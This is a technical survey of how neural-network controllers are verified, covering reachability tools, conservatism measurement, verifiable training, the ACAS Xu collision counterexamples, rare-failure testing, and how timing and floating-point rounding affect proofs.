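The quadrotor's controller must bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there, within a 5-second horizon. Three positions and three velocities may each start up to 0.4 from zero. JuliaReach could prove the property only when they started within 0.004 of zero, a set 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions and a trillion times smaller in volume. Covering the full set with pieces of that size, at about 10 seconds each, would take one computer about 300,000 years. Larger pieces might also work. Other settings might too, because JuliaReach kept only first-order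 terms in the state in this run.

A user who had only JuliaReach might conclude that the quadrotor controller was nearly impossible to verify, although CORA had no difficulty with it.

CartPole is hard for different reasons. Its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, making 500 decisions, ten times as many as in the cruise benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this frequency makes the tools more conservative. The cart must also stay within 0.001 of the middle of its rail from the eighth second on, although it may start 0.1 away, so the computed range has to shrink by a factor of 100. CORA managed this only after its developers cut each radius of the initial set to 40% of its original size, which left 2.6% of the volume.

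An inconclusive result thus depends on the tool, its settings and the margin that the specification leaves, as well as on the controller. On the double pendulum, for example, CORA returned "unknown" after 6 seconds, while the other two tools found proofs by splitting the initial set. CORA can also split sets, as it did for the navigation task, so more splitting might have produced a proof here too. Anyone who reports that a controller "could not be verified" should therefore say which tool they used, how large the initial set was and how much splitting they allowed.

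### CLIPPER

Akinwande and colleagues designed CLIPPER, released in September 2026, to analyse the plant with the methods that work best for networks. It first encloses each nonlinear plant equation between linear pieces on a grid. It then replaces these pieces with one upper and one lower plane over the box of states being analysed, and adjusts the planes' slopes to tighten the bounds. The planes have the same form as the lines that bound a ReLU, so a single backward pass can cover the network and plant together over all time steps.

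If the resulting bound does not prove the property, CLIPPER uses branch and bound, splitting either states or neurons. It chooses a split by using gradients to estimate how much each one would improve the bound.

On the competition's benchmarks, CLIPPER always split states and never neurons. The wheeled vehicle's controller has 500 neurons, but only 7 had inputs that could take either sign in the first pass. Most of the error came from the plant's equations. For small controllers like these, a better network verifier would do little to reduce conservatism.

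Akinwande and colleagues converted 12 problems from the 2025 competition to discrete time steps and tested six tools on them. CLIPPER solved 10, CORA 8 and immrax 7. Four of the problems have specifications that are false in discrete time, and for these, computing a reachable set counted as a solution. CLIPPER solved all four. Of the eight specifications classed as true, CLIPPER proved six and CORA five.

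No tool proved the other two, the quadrotor and the docking controller. They count as true only because sampling found no violation. CORA failed on the quadrotor even though it had proved the continuous-time version. The two versions are different systems, and the timing model can change a verdict, as a later section explains.

CLIPPER covers more problems than CORA but is usually less precise. CORA's final set had the smallest volume on six problems, and CLIPPER's did on two. CLIPPER's boxes still cause wrapping, so it splits more to compensate. The extra splitting takes time, and CLIPPER needed 79 seconds for the wheeled vehicle, compared with 13 for CORA.

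The competition's controllers take a handful of numbers as input, whereas many real controllers use camera images. Akinwande and colleagues therefore also tried CLIPPER on an emergency braking system in which a second network generates the images from the distance to an obstacle. In 2025, Cai, Fan and Bak had divided the system's distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. In 3,868 of them, 5,000 simulations per cell produced no crash, but their verifier did not find a proof of safety. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of these cells safe, some of them without analysing the network, because drag alone would stop the car in time. That left 2,752 cells, or 28% of the total, with no crash in simulation and no proof of safety.

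### Measuring the excess

The braking example does not reveal how many of the open cells are safe. To measure conservatism directly, one needs the true reachable set, which is usually unknown. It is possible to bound it from both sides, however. For one state variable at one time, let $\hat w$ be the width of the computed range, $w$ the width of the true range and $w_{\text{in}}$ the width of a range known to be reachable. Then

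$$w_{\text{in}} \le w \le \hat w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\hat w}{w} \;\le\; \frac{\hat w}{w_{\text{in}}}.$$

If $w_{\text{in}}$ is half of $\hat w$, the computed range is at most twice as wide as the true one.

Test runs are the simplest source of $w_{\text{in}}$. If the initial set is connected and the final state depends continuously on the initial state, every value between the lowest and highest sampled values is reachable. Runs that miss the extremes make a tool look more conservative than it is.

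A program can also compute an inner approximation, a set that contains only reachable states. Goubault and Putot do this in *RINO* (2022), which presents a tool of that name. Suppose $f(x)$ is the final value of a variable when the run starts from $x$, with $x$ between $c - r$ and $c + r$, and suppose the slope of $f$ always lies between $m > 0$ and $M$. Then the true range contains the first of these intervals and lies inside the second:

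$$[\,f(c) - m r,\; f(c) + m r\,] \quad\text{and}\quad [\,f(c) - M r,\; f(c) + M r\,].$$

With slopes between 0.8 and 1.2, for instance, the outer interval is at most 1.5 times as wide as the true range. If the slope may be zero, the inner interval shrinks to a point. If the tool also has only an approximate value for $f(c)$, it may find no inner interval.

The inner and outer ranges that Goubault and Putot published give the following ratios at the end of each run:

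| System | Variable | Computed width | Width proved reachable | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise controller | follower's position | 1.141 m | 0.843 m | 74% |
| Oscillator with rotating mass | cart's velocity | 0.0275 | 0.0192 | 70% |
| Oscillator with rotating mass | cart's position | 0.0258 | 0.0126 | 49% |
| Small two-variable benchmark | first variable | 0.0518 | 0.0131 | 25% |

The computed range for the following car's position after 5 seconds is at most 35%, or about 0.3 m, too wide. An error of this size prevents a proof only if the cars come within 0.3 m of breaking the distance rule. For the lead car, which has no neural controller, the inner and outer ranges agree to all the digits given. These figures are for a smaller initial set than the competition's, with the lead car's starting position known to within 1 m instead of 20 m.

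A low ratio does not prove that a tool is conservative. In the two-variable benchmark, sampled runs filled almost the whole outer range, so the outer bound was tight and the ratio was low because the inner bound was poor. RINO also found no inner range for several variables, including the speed and acceleration of the following car.

Comparing RINO with other tools gives a lower bound on how conservative those tools are. On a three-variable benchmark, an older tool called ReachNN* computed a range for the third variable that was nine times as wide as RINO's. Since RINO's range contains the true one, the ReachNN* range was at least nine times as wide as the true range.

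Such comparisons only work if both tools analyse the same system. For the oscillator, RINO and a tool called Verisig 2.0 gave non-overlapping ranges for the rotating mass's angular velocity, 0.31 to 0.33 and 0.49 to 0.52. These ranges cannot both contain the reachable states of one system, so either the tools were set up differently or one result is wrong. Comparing only the widths of the ranges, which differ by 28%, would not reveal this problem.

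Goubault and Putot's results also show that the effect of a setting can be hard to predict. When they cut the time step from 0.05 to 0.01 seconds, the computed range for one controller nearly doubled in width. With shorter steps, the tool must enclose the set more often.

Inner and outer approximations are also useful for backward analysis. The FABRIC method of Akinwande and colleagues computes both for the set of states that lead to a target. Without disturbances, every state that can reach the target is certain to reach it, so any gap between the two approximations is computational error. When there are disturbances, part of the gap comes from states that can reach the target but are not certain to.

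Some theorems bound the excess in advance. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) derives such a bound for a method that stores intervals. It uses contraction theory, which studies how fast neighbouring runs approach each other or separate. The theorem assumes that the network acts continuously, but most controllers in the competition use sample-and-hold.

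Many papers report volumes instead of widths, and volumes make differences look larger. A set that is 10% too wide in each of 12 dimensions has 3.1 times the true volume. In four dimensions, a volume 3.3 times as large corresponds to only about 35% extra width in each dimension.

### Training a controller to be verifiable

Instead of improving the tool, engineers can train a controller that is easier to verify. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, include the verifier's set calculations in the training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the network receives one observation at a time and learns to choose commands that earn a high reward. In their method, it receives a whole set of observations, all those within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true state. The program encloses the resulting commands in a zonotope,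 and in the simpler of two variants the training maximises

$$Q(s, c) \;-\; \frac{\eta}{\varepsilon} \sum_i \ln d_i.$$

$Q(s,c)$ is the estimated future reward for giving the central command $c$ in state $s$, $d_i$ is the width of the set of commands in dimension $i$, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The second term rewards networks whose commands change little when the observation changes slightly. This reduces both the tool's excess and the size of the true set of commands.

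The competition's navigation task tests the effect. A robot has to drive around an obstacle and be in a goal region after 6 seconds. The task has two controllers with the same architecture and specification, one with standard training and the other with set-based training.

| Tool | Standard controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
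| JuliaReach | not proved | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result | 33 s |

CORA became about 180 times as fast, and CROWN-Reach 6 times as fast. CORA's larger gain is unsurprising, because its developers include members of the team that devised the training and it uses a generalised form of zonotopes. But tools that store sets in other ways also benefit. Wendl and colleagues also tried NNV, which failed on the standard controller and needed 1,903 seconds for the set-trained one.

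Across the benchmarks, set-trained controllers could be verified under observation errors up to 9 times as large as the other controllers could tolerate. But a quadrotor that moves only up and down flew more slowly and reached its goal later with the most robust controller. When observation errors are small or absent, such controllers can do worse than standard ones. A larger $\eta$ increases robustness to large errors but slightly reduces the guaranteed performance near zero error.

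Training also takes longer. The simpler variant took about 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as standard training on three small tasks and nearly 8 times as long on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

There is some evidence that the training improves robustness in tests, and not just in proofs. It comes from Hopper, a simulated robot whose controllers can only be tested because no existing verifier can handle it. Wendl and colleagues ran 200 trajectories with random observation noise and 50 under an attack that chooses errors to change the robot's commands as much as possible. The set-trained controllers' worst runs were better than those of the comparison controllers. This is encouraging, but the tests covered only one simulated robot and were run by the method's developers.

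The usual alternative is adversarial training, which trains the network on individual observations chosen to mislead it. Wendl and colleagues found that this made controllers more robust to the attack used in training, but did not improve the performance that CORA could guarantee. Their evidence does not quite support their conclusion that adversarial training only helps against its own attack. CORA's guarantee is a lower limit on the worst-case reward, and attacks give an upper limit. A controller's true worst case may improve without changing the lower limit if the computed reachable set is too large to show the improvement.

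The competition's double pendulum has a "less robust" and a "more robust" controller, and these names can also mislead. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved that the "less robust" controller meets its specification, while CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found that the "more robust" one violates its own. These results don't show which controller is more robust, because the specifications differ. Both pendulums start with two angles and two angular velocities between 1.0 and 1.3. The "less robust" controller has to keep all four between −1.7 and 2 for 1 second, and the "more robust" one has to keep them between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. The highest starting value is therefore 0.7 below the upper limit for the first controller but only 0.2 below it for the second. Comparing their robustness would require testing both against the same specification.

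## Which failures does verification find that simulation misses?

A proof attempt sometimes fails because the controller is unsafe. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that chooses which way an unmanned aircraft should turn. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that a set of neural networks trained for this task prevents collisions. They instead found collisions, some at speeds where 150 million random simulations had produced none.

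### Open-loop and closed-loop properties

The designers of ACAS Xu computed the best advice in advance and stored it in tables of more than 2 GB. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020), this is too much for older avionics, but networks that approximate the tables need only about 3 MB. The networks in Bak and Tran's study imitate an early prototype, so the results do not show that the tables, or any system in service, are unsafe.

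Once a second, the controller issues one of five advisories: no turn ("clear of conflict"), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. It uses 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speed of each aircraft.

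Most research on these networks deals with open-loop properties, which concern a single output of a single network. One such property requires a turn whenever the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. The benchmark in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) has ten properties of this kind, and *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) still uses one of them to compare tools.

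A network can satisfy the property about an intruder straight ahead even if it turns the wrong way or turns too late, or if the next network reverses the turn a second later. Whether the aircraft collide depends on their speeds and on a minute or more of successive advisories. A longer list of properties would probably not solve the problem. Clavière and colleagues point out that engineers usually have only examples of what a network should output, not a complete specification. The requirement itself is that the two aircraft never come too close from any start outside the system's range, which is a closed-loop property.

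### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft carrying the system obeys every advisory immediately. They checked once a second and counted a collision when the aircraft were less than 500 ft apart horizontally with no vertical separation. The aviation term for this is a near mid-air collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, puts the chance that such an event is an actual collision below 10%.

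Their method starts from the collision and works backwards:

1. Round the state before it enters the network, at first to steps of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees. All states in one cell of this grid then get the same advisory, so a single run of the network shows what the controller does in the whole cell.
2. Divide the collision states into pieces. There are 4 position cells, 11 speeds for the aircraft with the system, 12 for the intruder, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 kinds of vertical motion, which makes 1,267,200 pieces.
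3. For each piece $S$, compute where the aircraft were one second earlier. At a fixed turn rate $u$ the equations of motion are linear, with some matrix $A_u$, so the earlier set is exactly $e^{-A_u}S$.
4. Find the grid cells that this earlier set touches, and run each of the five networks that could have been active on each cell. Keep a cell only if the network's output is the advisory assumed in step 3.
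5. Repeat from the cells that remain. Stop when none are left, or when a cell lies more than 60,760 ft from the intruder, where the system is not yet active.

A cell that far out is the start of a path to a collision. If no piece leads back to such a cell, the rounded system is safe. The method needs no bounds on neurons, so it avoids the relaxation error described earlier, and the size of the network matters little. However, the number of cells would become unmanageable if the network had many more inputs.

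A path to a collision in the rounded system may not exist in the original one, so Bak and Tran replay it without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the counterexample is real. If they don't, the program halves one of the grid steps and tries again. Bak and Tran prove that this process ends either with a real counterexample or with a proof for the rounded system, although in the worst case the grid has to become as fine as the computer's number format.

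Clavière and colleagues had analysed the same network design forwards in time, for level flight at fixed speeds of 700 and 600 ft/s and an intruder first detected at 8,000 ft. After 12 days of computation, they had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe and left the other 9.7% undecided. However, their proof has the advantages of covering every instant between control steps and applying to the networks without rounding.

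Bak and Tran also compared their method's running time with that of *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), in which Julian and Kochenderfer took 227 processor-hours to verify a simpler system at one fixed pair of aircraft speeds. The backward method verified the rounded version of the larger networks at the same speeds in 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about two processor-hours at most.

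### The collisions

On the full range of speeds, the program usually found a real collision within a minute, even on its coarsest grid. Bak and Tran published four in detail:

| Case | Speed of aircraft with the system | Intruder's speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn as soon as the intruder is in range | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 309 ft apart after 58 s |
| Turn back into the intruder's path | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 254 ft apart after 61 s |
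| Fast aircraft, changing vertical separation | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 498.5 ft apart after 75 s |
| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | less than 500 ft apart after almost 160 s |

The second case is the most worrying. The intruder comes from behind, and the slower aircraft has already left its path. At a distance of about 54,500 ft, the system orders a right turn and keeps the aircraft turning for 54 seconds, through almost 90 degrees, until the two meet. If the system had done nothing, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 ft apart, as calculated from the published starting values.

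Bak and Tran think the collision in the slow-intruder case was probably caused by how the network receives the intruder's direction, which is as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. When the intruder crosses the line directly behind the aircraft, this angle jumps from one end of the range to the other, although the relative positions of the two aircraft have barely changed. At that moment the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn.

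The fast-aircraft case is much less serious, since the distance was only 1.5 ft below the limit.

Most of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for fast aircraft only. With a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe for speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, in a proof that took 32 minutes and involved 3.7 million cases. The proof doesn't cover the original networks, because rounding can change the output near the boundary between two advisories. An operator could make it apply by building the rounding step into the real controller, which would probably reduce performance slightly. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,000 ft/s can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Neither limitation affects the counterexamples, which come from the original networks.

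### Random simulation of the same system

Researchers had estimated the networks' collision risk from 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran batches of the same size under the assumptions of their proof, with starting states drawn uniformly from the operating range. They ran 100 batches for level flight and 100 for changing vertical separation, or 150 million runs of each kind.

| | Level flight | Changing vertical separation |
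|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest aircraft with the system in a simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest in a collision found by the backward method | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

Simulation does show that the system is unsafe in level flight, since a batch averages 17 collisions and will almost never have none. But it misses some of the dangerous intruder speeds. The backward method found a collision with an intruder at 390 ft/s, whereas every collision in the level-flight simulations involved an intruder flying at 928 ft/s or more. A tester who relied on those simulations might wrongly conclude that slower intruders pose no danger.

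Most of the random runs are uninformative because the aircraft would not come close to each other anyway. An intruder 62,000 ft away will pass within 500 ft of the other aircraft only if its relative course points within about half a degree of that aircraft, which happens in about one uniform draw in 400. Without an avoidance system, a batch would therefore contain a few thousand conflicts, and the networks reduce this number by more than 99%.

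Aviation authorities accept a similar comparison, the risk ratio, as a safety measure. It divides the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system by the probability without it. Bak and Tran warn that a system can score well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in their second case.

### What a clean test shows

As explained earlier, $N$ independent runs, each with failure probability $p$, all succeed with probability $(1-p)^N$. After a clean test, the 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

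$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

For a clean batch of 1.5 million runs, the upper bound on the failure probability is 2 in a million. With changing vertical separation, Bak and Tran's average of 0.07 collisions per batch corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 21 million, well below the bound. At this rate, a tester who ran one batch would see no collisions with probability $e^{-0.07}$, or 93%. A tester who saw none could correctly state that the failure probability is below 2 in a million, but would be wrong to conclude that the system never causes a collision. A 95% chance of seeing at least one collision would require about 64 million runs.

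The bound and the counterexample are both correct, because the bound limits the total probability of all starting states that lead to failure, while the counterexample proves that at least one such state exists. The figure of 0.07 is uncertain because it comes from only about seven collisions in 150 million runs.

The probability also depends on how the tester draws the starting states. The earlier study, which used realistic encounters with manoeuvring aircraft and sensor noise, found a collision probability of about 1 in 10,000. Bak and Tran's level-flight rate for the same networks is about 1 in 90,000. Encounter models describe aircraft that are already near each other, while most of the uniform draws never bring them together. Converting one rate into the other would require knowing how often each kind of encounter occurs.

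When failures are rare, testers can draw dangerous starts more often than they occur and correct for this afterwards. If $f(x)$ is the probability density of start $x$ in real use and $q(x)$ is the density the tester samples from, the failure probability is

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ fails}\}\,\frac{f(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

This method, called importance sampling, works badly if $q$ almost never produces some starts that matter, because the few that do appear get enormous weights. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) avoids this by mixing some draws from the real distribution into $q$. If a tenth of the draws come from $f$, no run can have a weight above ten. The method makes it practical to estimate small probabilities, which matter in aviation, where safety rules can require fewer than one catastrophic failure in a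 billion flight hours.

### Searching for failures

Falsification changes the inputs to push a run's smallest margin below zero, so it makes use of near misses, which random testing does not. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The search chooses seven values for the throttle and three for the brake. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 within the 20 seconds, a margin of 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives 120.2, which violates the rule.

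Standard search programs use only numerical data. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead had a language model choose the inputs, given the names of the signals, the results of earlier runs and the time when the margin was smallest. This method needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools on 14 of 21 benchmark specifications. On six of them it usually found a violation on the first try, plausibly because the signal names let the model use general knowledge, such as that opening the throttle makes a car go faster.

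For neural controllers, a search can also use the network's internal activity. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifyAI, a tool that keeps inputs that produce new patterns of activity and searches near them for smaller margins.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances in a simulation. The learner gets a reward for causing a failure, a penalty equal to the miss distance if the run ends without one, and the logarithm of the disturbance's probability at every step. This scoring favors failures that need no improbable events. The method found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 encounters with a prototype of ACAS Xa, a related system for crewed aircraft, while ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing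 time.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy et al., 2026) added errors to a commercial self-driving truck's estimate of a nearby vehicle's position. The truck never collided in 2,000 random simulations. When adaptive stress testing chose the errors, it collided in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, which repeatedly trained a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, produced only nine collisions in 300 runs, but the errors that caused them were far more likely to occur than those chosen by adaptive stress testing.

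The 94.6% figure measures how well the search had learned to cause collisions, not how often the truck fails. The random test found no failures, which still puts an upper bound of about 0.15% on the failure probability under the assumed sensor errors.

A low success rate in a search for failures is also a poor measure of safety. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, trained a program to steer two ships so that a third, with automatic collision avoidance, would hit one of them. It succeeded in 68 of 100 traffic situations. When they changed the avoidance rule from turning right to turning left, the same program succeeded in only 19. But after further training on both rules it succeeded in 55, so most of the apparent improvement in safety arose because the program had not been trained against the new rule.

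Besides verification, Bak and Tran used only random simulation to look for collisions. A guided search might have found many of the same collisions, but it could not have produced their proof for fast aircraft.

### When is a counterexample too improbable to matter?

Developers can object that a counterexample will never happen in practice, and sometimes they are right. Lee and colleagues note that in many domains failures can almost always be reached. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into one's lane at the last moment, and no controller can prevent the crash. Of the truck's nine collisions under the generative model, four were unavoidable because the truck could not have braked hard enough. Such cases are weak evidence about the quality of the controller.

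The reply is weaker against Bak and Tran's collisions, because the intruder flies straight and the sensors work perfectly, so only the starting situation can be improbable. It probably is in the second case, where an intruder at about 750 mph, close to the speed of sound at sea level, overtakes an aircraft flying at 78 mph. In the slow-intruder case, the speeds are an unremarkable 266 and 76 mph. Even so, such collisions must be rare among uniformly drawn starting situations. About 112 million of the level-flight simulations had an intruder slower than 900 ft/s, and none ended in a collision, which puts the probability below roughly 3 in 100 million.

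That number supports the reply only if real encounters resemble uniform draws. A drone that flies the same survey route under the same approach path every day repeats nearly the same encounter geometry. If that geometry lies in a failing region, a collision is no longer improbable. The reply also fails if someone wants to cause a collision, since an attacker can start from a published counterexample. It fails too if the cause of the failure is also present in common situations. The jump in the intruder's direction occurs whenever an intruder crosses directly behind the aircraft, so it may cause other collisions besides the one it probably caused.

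An improbable failure can also be worth fixing. In simulations with three aircraft, Lee and colleagues found cases in which all three received conflicting messages and were told to climb at the same rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers of ACAS X already knew of the problem and were working on it, although they considered it very rare.

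## Does the proof cover the program that runs?

A verifier analyses a mathematical description of a controller, but the machine runs a program that reads the state only at certain moments, takes time to compute and rounds nearly every number. These differences can invalidate a proof even when the sensors are perfect and the plant's equations are exact. The verifier is also a program and can have bugs.

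### When the controller acts

In the competition's single pendulum benchmark, the verification result depends on how the model treats time. A motor must swing a pendulum back towards upright. The pendulum starts 1.0 to 1.175 radians from upright, falling away at up to 0.2 rad/s. Between 0.5 and 1 second after the start, its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian. The controller reads the state every 0.05 seconds.

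CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this property under sample-and-hold. The fourth tool, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, in which the network's output follows the state at every instant. The controller fails under continuous feedback. Sasaki and colleagues show a simulated run that starts from the largest angle and speed and is still outside the allowed range after 0.5 seconds.

Akinwande and colleagues found a violation in a third model, which moves forward in discrete steps by the forward Euler rule:

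$$x_{k+1} = x_k + f(x_k, u_k)\,\Delta t.$$

The rule treats the rates of change at the start of a step as constant until the step ends. The competition's organisers prescribe it for discrete-time versions of the benchmarks.

Another benchmark, TORA, is the oscillator from earlier sections, in which a rotating mass stabilises a cart on a spring. Two of its controllers must bring the cart's position and velocity into a goal region within 5 seconds. All four tools in the competition proved that both controllers do this, but Akinwande and colleagues list both specifications as false.

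| Problem | Sample-and-hold | Continuous feedback | Forward Euler steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | proved by three tools | violated | violated |
| TORA, both goal-reaching controllers | proved by three tools | proved by immrax | violated |

The TORA specifications are the same in both studies: the initial set, goal region, 5-second horizon and control period of 0.5 seconds all agree. The plant models differ, and the Euler version checks the goal only at the ends of the steps. The cart obeys

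$$\dot x_1 = x_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = -x_1 + 0.1 \sin x_3,$$

where $x_1$ is its position, $x_2$ its velocity and $x_3$ the angle of the rotating mass. Without the small sine term, the cart would swing on its spring forever with constant amplitude $\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$. A forward Euler step of 0.5 seconds multiplies this amplitude by $\sqrt{1 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.118$, so ten steps roughly triple it.

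Without the sine term, the cart's equations take it from the middle of the initial set, (−0.76, −0.44), to (0.21, −0.85) after 5 seconds. That is just outside the goal region, where $x_1$ lies between −0.1 and 0.2 and $x_2$ between −0.9 and −0.6. The Euler steps take it to (1.51, −2.21), which is 1.86 away from the goal. The controller can't make up the difference, because it affects the cart only through the sine term, which can move the cart by at most 0.87 over ten steps. The goal is also out of reach at every earlier step.

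Therefore, no controller could meet the specification in the Euler model. The verdict "false" is correct for that model, but it results from the step size and is not evidence about the two networks. Akinwande and colleagues warn that continuous-time results do not automatically carry over to discrete time.

The pendulum's Euler steps are ten times shorter, and their error is smaller. Under a constant acceleration $a$, an object starting from rest moves $at^2/2$ in time $t$, but Euler steps of length $h$ give $at(t-h)/2$. After 0.5 seconds with steps of 0.05, the Euler distance is 10% too small. Suppose the pendulum starts at 1.175 radians, moving away from upright at 0.2 rad/s, and accelerates towards upright at a constant 2.3 rad/s². After 0.5 seconds its true angle is 0.988 radians, which is within the limit of 1, but the Euler model puts it at 1.016. The real acceleration isn't constant,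 but an error of this size can change the verification result when the margin is small.

### Sampling and delay

Continuous feedback and sample-and-hold can give different results even when the plant's equations are solved exactly. Take a plant with $\dot x = u$ and a controller with $u = -10x$, which pushes the error $x$ towards zero. With continuous feedback, the error shrinks by the factor $e^{-10h}$ in a time $h$. Under sample-and-hold with period $h$, the command stays at $-10x_k$ for the whole period, so

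$$x_{k+1} = (1 - 10h)\,x_k.$$

If the command also arrives one period late, the equation becomes $x_{k+1} = x_k - 10h\,x_{k-1}$. For the periods in the table, the error then oscillates, and its long-run amplitude changes by a factor of $\sqrt{10h}$ per period.

| Period | Continuous feedback | Sample-and-hold | Sample-and-hold, one period late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.10 s | 0.37 | 0 | 1.00 |
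| 0.15 s | 0.22 | −0.5 | 1.22 |
| 0.25 s | 0.08 | −1.5 | 1.58 |

Each entry is the factor by which the error is multiplied in one period. A negative factor means the system overshoots, and a factor larger than 1 in absolute value means the error grows. With continuous feedback, the loop is always stable. Under sample-and-hold, it becomes unstable when the period exceeds 0.2 seconds, and a delay of one period halves that limit.

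Sampling every 0.05 seconds makes the error shrink faster than continuous feedback does, because the controller keeps applying a command computed for a larger error. The same effect may explain why the pendulum's controller succeeds under sample-and-hold and fails with continuous feedback. Faster sampling is therefore not always safer for a particular network. Upgrading the pendulum's processor to run the controller much more often could invalidate the proof.

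Most of the competition's benchmarks specify a control period but no delay, so the proofs assume that the command changes at the moment the sensors are read. Real controllers need time to read the sensors, run the network and send the command. A verifier can include a fixed delay by storing the previous command as an extra state variable. If the delay varies, the proof has to cover its whole range. *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (2022) includes time delays among its uncertainties. It bounds how far the real loop's output can drift from an ideal reference loop's, and applies the method to a robot arm and a lunar lander.

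### Rounding

Verifiers usually treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. The common single-precision format keeps 24 binary digits, or about 7 decimal ones, and double precision keeps 53, or about 16. From $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$ upwards, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 2 apart, so $2^{24} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{24}$. A program that works from left to right therefore computes

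$$2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24} = 0 \text{ in single precision}, \qquad 1 \text{ in double precision}.$$

If the program subtracts first, as in $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$, the result is 1 in single precision as well. The order of operations therefore affects the answer, unlike in exact arithmetic. Every neuron adds up its weighted inputs in an order that depends on the software library, the processor and the number of network inputs that the program handles at once. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next.

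Rounding can also break general properties of a function. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, an activation function defined as $x/(|x|+1)$. It always rises with $x$ in exact arithmetic, but in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at $x = 15$ to 0.93749994 at $x = 15.0000029$. A proof that assumes the function never falls therefore does not hold for the program.

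Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output of the ideal, real-number network. It is practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program can produce. A theoretically sound verifier may not be practically sound, even if it handles its own rounding errors correctly, because the deployed program may use a different precision or order of operations. Szász and colleagues tested well-known verifiers described as theoretically sound, and every one could be made to give wrong results about how a deployed network behaves.

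Their networks were image classifiers built to deceive verifiers. The result matters to a company that accepts a network from a supplier it doesn't trust, but it is much weaker evidence about a controller that its own developers trained in the ordinary way.

An earlier paper, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020), showed that a verifier can be wrong even about networks that were not designed to produce false certifications. Jia and Rinard used adversarial training to make image classifiers robust, then found images that a verifier had certified but that standard software misclassified. They dimmed each image until the verifier would only just certify it, then searched for a misclassification by changing its pixels by about 0.0000002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such inputs have almost no margin, so even a tiny rounding error can change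 the result.

### Is rounding error large enough to matter?

For most controllers of the kind in the competition, rounding matters far less than errors in the plant's equations. A neuron with 20 inputs and a constant term adds 21 numbers, which in single precision gives a rounding error of at most about 1/800,000 of the sum of their absolute values. How much the error grows in later layers depends on the weights. If rounding in the cruise controller changed the car's acceleration by 0.0001 m/s², always in the same direction, the car would be 1.25 mm from where it should be after 5 seconds. The drag that Tran and colleagues left out of their linear model changes a car's acceleration by about 0.045 m/s², 450 times as much.

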